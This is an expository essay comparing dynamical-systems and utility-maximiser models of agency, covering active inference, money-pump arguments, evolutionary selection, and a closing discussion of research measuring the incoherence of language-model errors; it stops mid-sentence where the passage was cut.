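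Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a window is open. The thermometer reads "cold" 90% of the time if the window is open and 30% of the time if it is closed. After a cold reading, Bayes's rule gives a 43% chance that the window is open. This belief has a free energy of 0.868 nats, compared with 0.984 nats for the old belief of 20%. If the agent can hold any belief, minimising free energy gives the same answer as Bayes's rule. If it can hold only simple beliefs, minimising free energy gives the one nearest to that answer, without adding up probabilities over every possible state.

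To choose actions, the agent also needs a goal distribution $g$, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. Levine defines the expected free energy of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathcal F(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb E_\pi\bigl[-\log g(x_t)\bigr]-\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t).$$

The first sum is the expected surprise of future observations, measured relative to the goal. The second is the information the agent expects those observations to give about the hidden states $z_t$. The agent prefers policies with a low score.

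If we define utility as $u=\sum_t\log g(x_t)$, the first sum is expected utility with its sign reversed. Conversely, we can turn any utility over finitely many observations into a goal distribution by making each probability proportional to $e^u$. The difference between specifying a goal distribution and specifying a reward function is therefore partly one of notation. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that active inference needs no explicit reward function, but the engineer still has to specify preferred observations.

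The information term is a real difference. Suppose the goal distribution gives a warm room probability 0.9 and a cold room 0.1. Policy A leads to a warm room 80% of the time and provides no information. Policy B leads to a warm room 70% of the time and provides 0.3 nats of information. Their scores are

$$\mathcal F(A)=0.8(-\ln 0.9)+0.2(-\ln 0.1)=0.545,$$

$$\mathcal F(B)=0.7(-\ln 0.9)+0.3(-\ln 0.1)-0.3=0.465.$$

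Active inference picks B. An expected-utility maximiser with $u=\log g$ picks A, because B's expected surprise is 0.765 before we subtract the information.

An expected-utility maximiser might still choose B if the information would help it choose better tomorrow. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for such planning that needs less computation, since it credits the agent with what it learns one step ahead. But the agent gets this credit even if it will never use what it has learned.

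The choice also depends on the unit of utility, which is arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Doubling every utility raises the odds of warm to cold in the goal distribution from 9:1 to 81:1. The scores become 0.891 for A and 1.031 for B, so the active-inference agent switches to A. Unlike a utility function, then, a goal distribution also fixes how much expected utility the agent will give up for a nat of information.

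### Preferring a gamble to a sure thing

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, consider agents that observe the state directly. Observing the state removes all uncertainty about it, so the information term equals the entropy of future states. The expected free energy becomes the divergence between the agent's predicted and preferred distributions over states, so the agent does best when the two match.

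Suppose the preferred distribution is 90% warm and 10% cold. An action that makes the room warm for certain scores 0.105, while one that makes it warm 90% of the time scores 0, and lower is better. Preferring the second action violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. If warm is better than cold, warm for certain has to be at least as good as a lottery that sometimes gives cold, so no utility function over warm and cold rooms can reproduce this agent's choices.

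Utility could depend on the agent's own predictions, but the utility function would then be nearly as easy to fit as Shah's. The preference makes more sense in dynamical terms, as a tendency to keep the room warm 90% of the time. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) says the main difference between active inference and expected-utility approaches is how they treat this desired distribution, and questions whether it is wise to state preferences as a distribution.

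### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues also work out when the two approaches agree. They make the preferred probability of each state proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the state's reward, and let $\beta$ grow without limit. Doubling the utilities is equivalent to doubling $\beta$. In the example of the two policies, A wins once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.37. In the limit, only the states with the highest reward have nonzero preferred probability. The sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy then also has the highest expected reward, and the extra terms only break ties.

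The result also requires the agent to know the rewards and how its actions change the world, and if it can't see the state, its inferences about the state must be exact. The result also depends on how the agent plans. In active inference, "policy" usually means a fixed sequence of actions, not a rule that responds to new observations. The standard method weights each sequence by $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is its expected free energy, and picks the first action with the largest total weight. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this method maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further ahead.

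The standard method can go wrong when, for example, a traveller must choose between two roads. The left road later splits into two branches, only one of which is open today. Each is equally likely to be the open one, and a sign before the split shows which it is. The right road has no sign, and the traveller has a 60% chance of getting through whatever they do next. Any fixed sequence of moves that starts with the left road succeeds half the time, so the standard method chooses the right road. But a traveller who takes the left road and plans to follow the sign is certain to get through.

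A newer method called sophisticated inference fixes this by working backwards from the last decision, assuming that the agent will choose well at each later step given what it then sees. Under the same conditions, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Implementations usually approximate the inferences to save computation, so how close they come to maximising reward depends on how accurate those approximations are.

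The agreement therefore comes from making the information term negligible. Da Costa and colleagues don't regard pure reward maximisation as the ideal and cite evidence that people also explore and keep their options open. But exploration can be a good way to get more reward later.

### Goals as evidence

Control as inference, a framework within reinforcement learning, also treats choosing an action as inference. An engineer imagines an event called "optimal", gives it probability $e^r$ when the reward is $r$, and asks which actions are likely if the event occurred. This can go wrong if the agent also revises its beliefs about chance outcomes. Suppose one action gives a reward of −1 for certain, while another gives −2 or −0.2 with equal probability. The gamble has the lower average reward, −1.1, but it makes the event more likely, with probability 0.477 against 0.368. Millidge, Seth and colleagues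 (2020) explain in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that assuming the agent affects the world only through its actions can avoid this problem.

They find that the two frameworks differ mainly in where they encode the goal. Control as inference keeps the world model accurate and adds the goal separately. In active inference, the goal is a prior over observations, so the agent's model is biased towards predicting that it will get what it wants. This blurs the separation between goal and world model that makes an expected-utility maximiser easy to retarget.

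Millidge and colleagues show that one version of active inference is exactly equivalent to control as inference in a world where the agent sees every state. This version encodes the goal by biasing the probability of each observation given the state, instead of the overall probability of the observation. The goal then replaces the part of the model that described observations. Because this version has no term for expected information gain, it explores only by making its actions more random, while ordinary active inference seeks out informative observations.

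*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control with partial observation and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference.

### Where the information term comes from

The usual argument for expected free energy runs as follows. Agents minimise free energy, they can't yet know future observations, and so they must minimise the free energy they expect. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reject the last step. They compare two quantities:

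$$\text{free energy of the future}=\mathbb E\bigl[\log Q(z\mid x)-\log\tilde p(x,z)\bigr],$$

$$\text{expected free energy}=\mathbb E\bigl[\log Q(z)-\log\tilde p(x,z)\bigr].$$

$Q$ is what the agent predicts under a policy, and $\tilde p$ is its model biased towards the goal. The two free energies differ only in whether the first logarithm contains the belief after the observation or before it. Millidge and colleagues argue that the free energy of the future is the natural extension of variational free energy. Subtracting the expected information gain from it gives expected free energy, so the information term is, in their words, "present by construction".

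If inference is exact and the goal distribution is the one Levine uses, then $\tilde p(x,z)=g(x)\,Q(z\mid x)$. The free energy of the future is then $\mathbb E[-\log g(x)]$, which is expected utility with its sign reversed, so an agent that minimises it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If the goal instead biases the probability of observations given states, this free energy includes a penalty for gaining information, and the agent pursues its goal while exploring as little as possible.

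Millidge and colleagues suggest replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. The two quantities share an information term but differ in their other term. With exact inference and Levine's kind of goal, the terms of the new quantity add up to the divergence between predicted and desired observations.

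| Quantity the agent minimises | Policy A | Policy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise (free energy of the future) | 0.545 | 0.765 | A |
| Expected free energy | 0.545 | 0.465 | B |
| Expected free energy, utilities doubled | 0.891 | 1.031 | A |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.044 | 0.154 | A |

All of these quantities extend free energy to future observations, but they lead to different choices. So even if the free energy principle is true of every lasting thing, we need another reason to expect agents to act on expected free energy in particular. Some work called active inference departs further from free energy. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines an agent by a balance between curiosity and control over its future, and admits that the definition has rather weak formal grounds.

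### Utility as the length of a description

John Wentworth's essay *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* restates the translation between utility and log-probability in terms of codes. In the most efficient code for a distribution $g$, an outcome $x$ takes $-\log_2 g(x)$ bits. If the goal is 90% warm and 10% cold, reporting a warm room takes 0.15 bits and reporting a cold one takes 3.32 bits. Reports average 0.79 bits under policy A and 1.10 bits under policy B. Choosing the policy with the shorter average report is the same as maximising expected utility.

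The code must stay fixed. If the agent could change it, it could give a cold room a short description instead of heating it. This use of description length also differs from Yudkowsky's test for goals, in which an observer looks for a shorter description of an agent's behaviour. Here the agent's actions change the world so that the fixed code describes it more briefly.

A utility function that rises by one with every extra dollar, with no upper limit, has no corresponding goal distribution, because the numbers $e^u$ add up to infinity. Also, because every behaviour maximises some utility function, we can usually find a code that makes a given behaviour look like compression.

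### Where does the goal distribution come from?

The best-known objection to active inference is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected will happen. Levine explains that this follows if the agent measures surprise against its own predictions, and that the standard replies appeal to the goal distribution and the information term. If the goal distribution gives darkness and silence a probability of 0.01, each step in the dark room adds a penalty of 4.6 nats, and the agent learns nothing there to offset it.

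This answer requires the goal distribution to differ from what the agent expects to happen. But proponents try to unite the two models by deriving the goal from the dynamics. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston argues that the expected free energy of a system's state eventually becomes its surprisal. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) treats the surprisal of sensory outcomes as a cost, and concludes that the most likely paths of one class of systems will look as if they minimise expected cost while maximising expected information gain. The steady-state density then serves as the goal distribution.

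We can test this on the pole. Its steady-state density depends on the gusts as well as the controller, and the logarithm of that density is $-2x^2/\sigma^2$ plus a constant. If stronger gusts double $\sigma^2$, this supposed utility function becomes half as steep, so the controller would seem to penalise leaning half as much. Yet the rule is still $u=-3x$, and the engineer who chose it still has the cost $3x^2+u^2$.

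A tenant who can't afford heating raises the same problem. The tenant's flat is cold all winter, so a cold flat has low surprisal. If the steady state were the goal, the tenant would leave a free heater switched off.

A defender could reply that the relevant steady state belongs to the species. People survive only if their bodies stay near 37°C, so they inherit an expectation of warmth even if their own winters have been cold. This would explain why the tenant turns on the heater, but it makes the goal a product of natural selection. The free energy principle alone doesn't determine which goals selection favours.

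## Do competition and selection produce utility maximisers?

Natural selection might favour different goals in different species but the same way of pursuing them. Levine suggests that competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them to do so, because agents with inconsistent preferences lose resources. The two models of agency would then agree because selection, a dynamical process, would keep producing expected-utility maximisers.

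### A professor with cyclic preferences

An example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows how inconsistent preferences could cost an agent money. In 1955, a dean offers a candidate contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. They prefer contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and they prefer A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After swapping A for C, C for B and B for A, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

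As with the earlier fruit trades, no utility function over the contracts fits these preferences. Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a money pump.

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can escape. Suppose the dean will make only three offers. The candidate can foresee that if they accept the second, they will also accept the third and end up with A and $60 less. They would rather keep C, so they accept the first offer and refuse the second, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer.

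Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first demands $20 to go away and leave the candidate with A. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the candidate refuses that too, C. The candidate would accept C at the last step, so the second step is really a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and A less $20. If the candidate still prefers A at that price, they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

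Gustafsson uses this to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they force such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, and says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to do harm. But selection only acts on losses that actually happen. Suppose half of a population has cyclic preferences and loses 1% of its offspring per generation to exploiters. After 100 generations, its share will be about 27%. If keeping preferences consistent reduces offspring by 2%, the cyclic half will take over instead. Exploiters may also disappear once their victims become rare, and then nothing selects against the remaining cyclic preferences.

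### Having no preference either way

AI safety researchers often cite theorems in support of the coherence arguments that Shah discusses. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked these theorems and found none proving that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the supposed theorem more precisely and argues that it is false in general.

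A commenter on Thornley's essay replied with a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If nobody can make a profit by leading the agent round a loop of worlds, its preferences contain no cycle. If there are finitely many worlds, we can also give each one a number such that the agent never pays more for a move than the resulting increase in the number. Every move the agent pays for then raises the number, so the number's negative works like a Lyapunov function for the agent's trades. But, as the commenter acknowledges, an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences.

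An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap, meaning it finds neither of two options at least as good as the other. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the chooser were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap. So even if preferences are only dispositions to choose, completeness doesn't hold automatically, because we can test for gaps by improving one option slightly.

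Suppose a trader offers the egg's owner the album in exchange for the egg, and then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. Neither swap goes against the owner's preferences, but an owner who accepts both loses a dollar. Thornley points out that the owner need not accept both. They could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, they would refuse the second swap, because it would leave them with the egg and a dollar less. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy also never requires it to act against a preference.

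Gustafsson has a longer pump that is meant to force the owner to pay. The trader makes up to four offers:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg, and the trader leaves.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album less $1.

The owner might choose either way at the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks leaving them with the album less a dollar. Refusing also can't lead to anything they prefer to the album, so a cautious owner would accept the third offer. At the second offer, they would then be choosing between the egg less $2 and the album. They have no preference between these, so they might pay the $2. To avoid that risk, they pay $1 at the start.

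This reasoning depends on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still ahead can affect what it is rational to choose. Under this principle, the owner's earlier refusal of the album is irrelevant to later choices. Thornley's policy violates the principle, because an owner who follows the policy and remembers turning down the album will refuse the album less a dollar. Refusing the third offer is therefore no longer risky, and the owner has no reason to pay at the start.

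Separability may be a principle of rationality, but it seems to matter less for selection, because an owner who follows Thornley's policy doesn't lose the dollar. The policy requires memory, so two agents that own the same things and face the same offer may respond differently if they have turned down different things before. The dynamical model can include this memory in the agent's state.

### Two friends and a pizza

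A group can have preferential gaps even if every member is an expected-utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that they share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes both mushroom and pepperoni. Suppose they start with cheese and people keep offering them every topping except sausage. If the first offer is anchovy, they keep anchovy for good. If it is anything else, they end up with pepperoni. So the pair has two resting points, and the first offer determines which one they reach.

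No utility function over toppings represents the pair's preferences, although by Shah's construction some utility function over whole histories still fits. If having no preference meant equal utility, mushroom and anchovy would have equal utility, and so would anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility too, but both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Yet nobody can pump money from the pair, because no swap that both accept makes either of them worse off.

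Wentworth had argued four years earlier that markets work in the same way. A market's response to an offer depends on how earlier trades have distributed wealth among the traders, and that distribution can differ between two markets with the same total holdings. He concluded that a system can be impossible to exploit without being a utility maximiser, and that we can model such a system as a committee of utility maximisers in which each member has a veto.

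Wentworth and Lorell now reject this conclusion, because the friends can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With their vetoes they keep what they have, which gives David an average utility of 2 and John 1.5. If each gives up his veto, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni instead of mushroom or anchovy, and the averages rise to 2.5 and 2.

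The contract needs adjusting if the second situation is more common. If its probability is 3/4, David averages 2.5 with the vetoes and 2.25 without them, so he won't sign. But the friends can agree that John will give up his veto for certain and that David will lose his with probability 1/3, decided by a random draw when they sign. Anchovy is then as likely as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. This raises David's average from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Whatever the result of the draw, a utility function over toppings will then represent the pair's preferences.

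Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch. It assumes that both friends expect the same offers, and that they are far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or evolution could supply the foresight by adjusting the preferences of short-sighted traders in advance.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated plans. Under his rule, the agent considers its acceptable plans at each point and chooses any that wasn't worse than another acceptable plan when both were available. Petersen proves that this rule protects agents that reason backwards from their last decision from dominated plans, including when outcomes are uncertain. The rule builds on a proposal by Bradley (2015), who denies in *A Note on Incompleteness,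 Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires complete preferences.

Petersen also considers whether such an agent's preferences would gradually become complete anyway. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but this doesn't mean it preferred that one all along. If options the agent had never thought of keep appearing, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but he proves a limit on how many.

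The two results seem compatible. A planner with both friends' utilities would see that giving up the vetoes is better by both, and Petersen's rule would let it adopt that plan without first forming a complete ranking of toppings. It would make the same swaps as the friends who signed the contract, so an observer couldn't tell from the swaps whether it had completed its preferences or only chosen a good plan.

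In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition obviously removes systems that others can drain of resources, but that there is no equally strong reason for it to remove path-dependent preferences. The other replies that systems with such preferences pass up gains. Competition may penalise missed gains as well as losses, but only if a rival takes those gains and benefits enough to outgrow the system that missed them. Harris summarises a paper in which the philosopher Adam Bales disputes both the claim that AI will avoid exploitation and the claim that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.

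### When selection climbs and when it goes in circles

Evolution is a good test of these ideas, because biologists can write down exactly how selection changes a population. Suppose that a population contains several types that breed true. Let $p_i$ be the share of type $i$, and let its fitness $f_i$ be the average number of offspring it leaves. In the next generation its share is

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}.$$

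This is the discrete form of the replicator equation. If two types start with equal shares and have fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2, their new shares are 0.5/1.1 and 0.6/1.1, or about 0.455 and 0.545.

The equation has the same form as Bayes's rule. A type's share corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. (Fitness can exceed 1, but only the ratios matter.) If two hypotheses are equally likely and an observation is 1.2 times as probable under one as under the other, their probabilities after the observation are the same 0.455 and 0.545. So we can read the population's state as a belief that follows Bayes's rule, in the same sense as the coin counter's. This doesn't give the population a utility function. Without mutation, the equation also can't produce a new type, just as Bayes's rule can't add a new hypothesis.

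When each type's fitness is constant, the average fitness $\bar f$ also rises in every generation:

$$\bar f'-\bar f=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\bar f}.$$

In the example, the variance is 0.01 and the average rises from 1.1 to about 1.109. The average stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit, so the negative of average fitness is a Lyapunov function. If one type is fittest, a population of only that type is an attractor, and its basin contains every mixture that includes that type. In this simple case, the population moves towards the state with the highest average fitness.

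The agreement can disappear when a type's fitness depends on what the others do. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a type scores 1 for every opponent it beats and −1 for every opponent that beats it. In the continuous replicator equation, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's. With 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, rock's payoff is $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, paper's is $0.5-0.2=0.3$ and scissors' is $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, so paper spreads at rock's expense. Once paper is common, scissors spreads, and then rock again.

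The population's average payoff is

$$0.5(-0.1)+0.3(0.3)+0.2(-0.2)=0,$$

and it stays at zero throughout, because every win is somebody else's loss. The product of the three shares, here 0.03, also stays constant. The population therefore returns to its starting mixture and repeats the cycle for ever. If a disturbance changes the product, the population moves to another cycle and doesn't return. So no mixture in which all three types survive attracts its neighbours, and there is no maximum to approach.

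The Bayesian reading also fails here, since the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence shouldn't depend on how many people believe the hypothesis. Selection instead resembles the professor's cyclic preferences, because it replaces rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock. But there is no fee for each swap, so the cycle can continue. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a real example in 1996, in a Californian lizard whose males have three mating strategies, each of which does well against one of the others.

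Selection can lower average fitness on the way to an attractor. Suppose individuals meet in pairs. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Defectors always do better than cooperators in the same population, so they take over any population that contains some of them. If almost everyone cooperates at the start, the average payoff falls from about 3 to 1.

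### Do organisms maximise anything?

Each defector is still doing the best it can, given what the others do, so perhaps the maximiser is the individual organism rather than the population. From 1999 onwards, the biologist Alan Grafen tried to prove a connection between gene dynamics and organisms that act as if maximising fitness.

For the gene dynamics he used the Price equation. If organisms pass on their genes without bias, the expected change in a gene's frequency $p$ is

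$$\Delta p=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,g)}{\bar f},$$

where $g$ is the share of an organism's gene copies that are of this kind. For the two types with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2, the covariance is 0.05, and dividing by 1.1 gives the same rise of 0.045 as the replicator equation. For the optimisation, Grafen described an organism that chooses from a set of feasible traits or actions the one that maximises its fitness. He then proved four links between the two:

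- If every organism does as well as possible, selection isn't expected to change any gene's frequency, and no feasible mutant could spread.
- If all organisms do equally well but could do better, gene frequencies again stay the same, but some feasible mutant could spread.
- If organisms differ in how well they do, a gene's expected change depends on its covariance with success.
- If selection isn't expected to change any gene frequency and no feasible mutant could spread, every organism is doing as well as possible.

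The philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte argued in 2014 that these links don't quite justify biologists' working assumption that selection leads to well-adapted behaviour, because the links hold even when strong genetic constraints prevent organisms from becoming well adapted.

The sickle-cell gene is an example of such a constraint. One copy protects against malaria, while two cause severe illness. Suppose that fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. Selection will hold the gene at a frequency of 1/9. About 79% of people then have no copies and no protection, and the average fitness is 0.911. Average fitness would be higher if everyone had one copy, but couples who each have one copy will have some children with none and some with two.

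This example is consistent with Grafen's links because his test allows an imaginary mutant. A gene that gave every carrier the protection without the illness would spread, so the last link doesn't imply that these people are doing as well as possible. Whether such a mutation can ever occur depends on genetics, and the links don't settle it. They describe what would be true if selection had nothing left to improve, but they don't imply that a population will reach that state.

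In 2018 Okasha added the condition that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its evolved traits all contribute to a single goal, which he calls unity of purpose. Conflict between genes can undermine this unity. Male mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t-haplotype pass it on to about 90% of their offspring instead of half, because it disables sperm that lack it. Mice with two copies often die before birth, and males that survive are sterile. The t-haplotype spreads despite harming the mice that carry it, so it is hard to describe all of a mouse's evolved traits as serving the mouse's own fitness.

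Risk causes a different problem, even for an organism whose genes all cooperate. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely and affect every plant in a region. On average, a large-leaved plant has 2 offspring in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry one, and a small-leaved plant does the reverse. Over one wet year and one dry year, each type multiplies by $2\times0.5=1$, so neither increases in number. But if a gene makes each seed develop large or small leaves with equal probability, its carriers have 1.25 offspring on average every year and take over.

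These seeds behave as though they preferred a coin toss between leaf sizes to getting either size for certain. The independence axiom forbids this preference, as it does for the active-inference agent that prefers a 90% chance of warmth to certain warmth. Grafen solved this by measuring success relative to the population average. When half the plants have large leaves, the average plant has 1.25 offspring every year, so a large-leaved plant's relative success is 1.6 in a wet year and 0.4 in a dry one. This averages 1, as it does for small leaves, so the coin toss is no better or worse than either size. Expected utility can therefore describe the seeds again, but each plant's utility now depends on the other plants' leaf sizes.

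### Growing over time

Money that people keep reinvesting raises the same problem as the plants. Suppose that a fair coin multiplies someone's wealth by 1.5 if it lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The expected factor is 1.05, so each round raises expected wealth by 5%. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$. In the long run wealth therefore changes by a factor of

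$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$$

per round, which is a loss of about 5%. For someone who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected final wealth is about $13,150. The median is 52 cents, and the chance of finishing with more than $100 is about 14%. The expectation is high because of a few extremely lucky runs.

The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists have often used the wrong average. An expectation averages over many parallel copies of the player, while a real player lives through one sequence of rounds. He thinks people should maximise the rate at which their wealth grows over time, which would explain why someone would refuse this gamble without assuming a psychological dislike of risk. If each round instead added $50 or took away $40, regardless of the player's wealth, the average gain over time would be $5 a round, and the same person should accept as long as they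 could cover the early losses.

The obvious reply is that expected-utility theory doesn't tell anyone to maximise expected money. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that utility is the logarithm of wealth. The expected change in logarithmic utility from one round is

$$\tfrac12\ln1.5+\tfrac12\ln0.6=-0.053,$$

so someone with this utility function refuses. Maximising expected logarithmic utility is the same as maximising long-run growth when gains multiply, so for this gamble the two accounts recommend the same choice. Peters would answer that he has derived the logarithm from how wealth changes, whereas Bernoulli had to assume it.

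However, the derivation shows only which rule makes wealth grow fastest, and a person needn't want that. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow a utility function that rises by one with every dollar, and someone with that function should accept every round. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that long-run growth isn't the right aim for every investor, however long they invest.

Selection might favour fast growth regardless of what investors want. Suppose players bet repeatedly on a fair coin that adds 50% to their stake or takes away 40%. A player's wealth grows fastest in the long run if they stake a quarter of it each round. Each flip then multiplies their wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, which gives long-run growth of about 0.6% per round. If everyone bets on the same flips, then given enough time the players who stake a quarter will almost certainly own nearly all the money, and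 those who stake everything will have almost none.

With separate coins, a group that stakes everything each round can for a while have more total wealth than a group that stakes a quarter, even though most of its members have lost money. Suppose a million people each start with $100 and stake everything they have in each of twenty rounds, while another million stake a quarter. The median player ends with about $35 in the first group and about $113 in the second. But the first group's total wealth will almost certainly have grown to about 2.65 times its starting value, and the second group's to only about 1.28 times.

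## Are current AI systems better described as dynamical systems or as optimisers?

AI developers also use a form of selection, although they adjust one program's parameters instead of letting rival programs reproduce. A language model is a program that takes a text and gives probabilities for the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict human writing, then usually apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) says that language models before reinforcement learning are dynamical systems but not optimisers, and that developers have to train them to act as optimisers.

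Every language model is a dynamical system, with or without reinforcement learning. Its state is the text so far, and its rule draws the next word from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. A dynamical system can also be an optimiser. For example, the program that finds the square root of two is a dynamical system, and Flint counts it as an optimising system. The more useful questions are whether a language model keeps reaching a small set of outcomes despite disturbances, and whether we can predict it better by assuming that it has a goal.

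### Sorting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues study how models fail. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time might be pursuing the wrong goal. If its wrong answers differ from one run to the next, no single goal explains them. The researchers therefore put the same question to a model many times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

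The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error.

Suppose one system has a squared bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.05, so its error is 0.20 and its error-incoherence is 0.25. Another has a squared bias of 0.005 and a variance of 0.015, so its error is 0.02 and its error-incoherence is 0.75. The second system has less bias, less variance and a tenth of the error, but its error-incoherence is three times as high.

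*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. By this definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent, and a model that almost never errs can count as extremely incoherent.

The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and a set of safety questions, such as how a model feels about being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, sampling three answers with each set.

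On SWE-bench they recorded which unit tests each attempted repair passed. If a model passes a particular test with probability $p$, its error on that test is $1-p$. The squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is $p$. It is therefore 0.9 for a model that passes the test nine times in ten and 0 for one that always fails.

### Longer reasoning and scattered errors

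The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of this reasoning and found the increase for every frontier model and task they measured. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions, most steeply for o3-mini, which also started from the lowest level. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly.

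Questions that need longer reasoning also tend to be harder. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split each question's samples at the median length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both.

This still doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic, since a model may write more because it is wavering between two answers. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning in the developers' software, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think a higher limit may give a model more chance to go back and correct its mistakes. So long reasoning seems to be more a sign of scattered errors than a cause of them.

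Averaging several attempts also reduces variance. In a test with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, the variance of the averaged answer fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. However, averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### Do larger models make more scattered errors?

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the researchers describe the increase as noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar increase on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't. According to the LessWrong critique, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in the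 other four groups, and Qwen3's rising slopes are noise.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem when they reanalysed the raw data. In the multiple-choice experiments on size, each sample is a single letter. If a model's most common answer is right, the method assigns almost none of its error to bias, so the question scores about 1 however rarely the model slips. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Over a set of questions, the score is roughly

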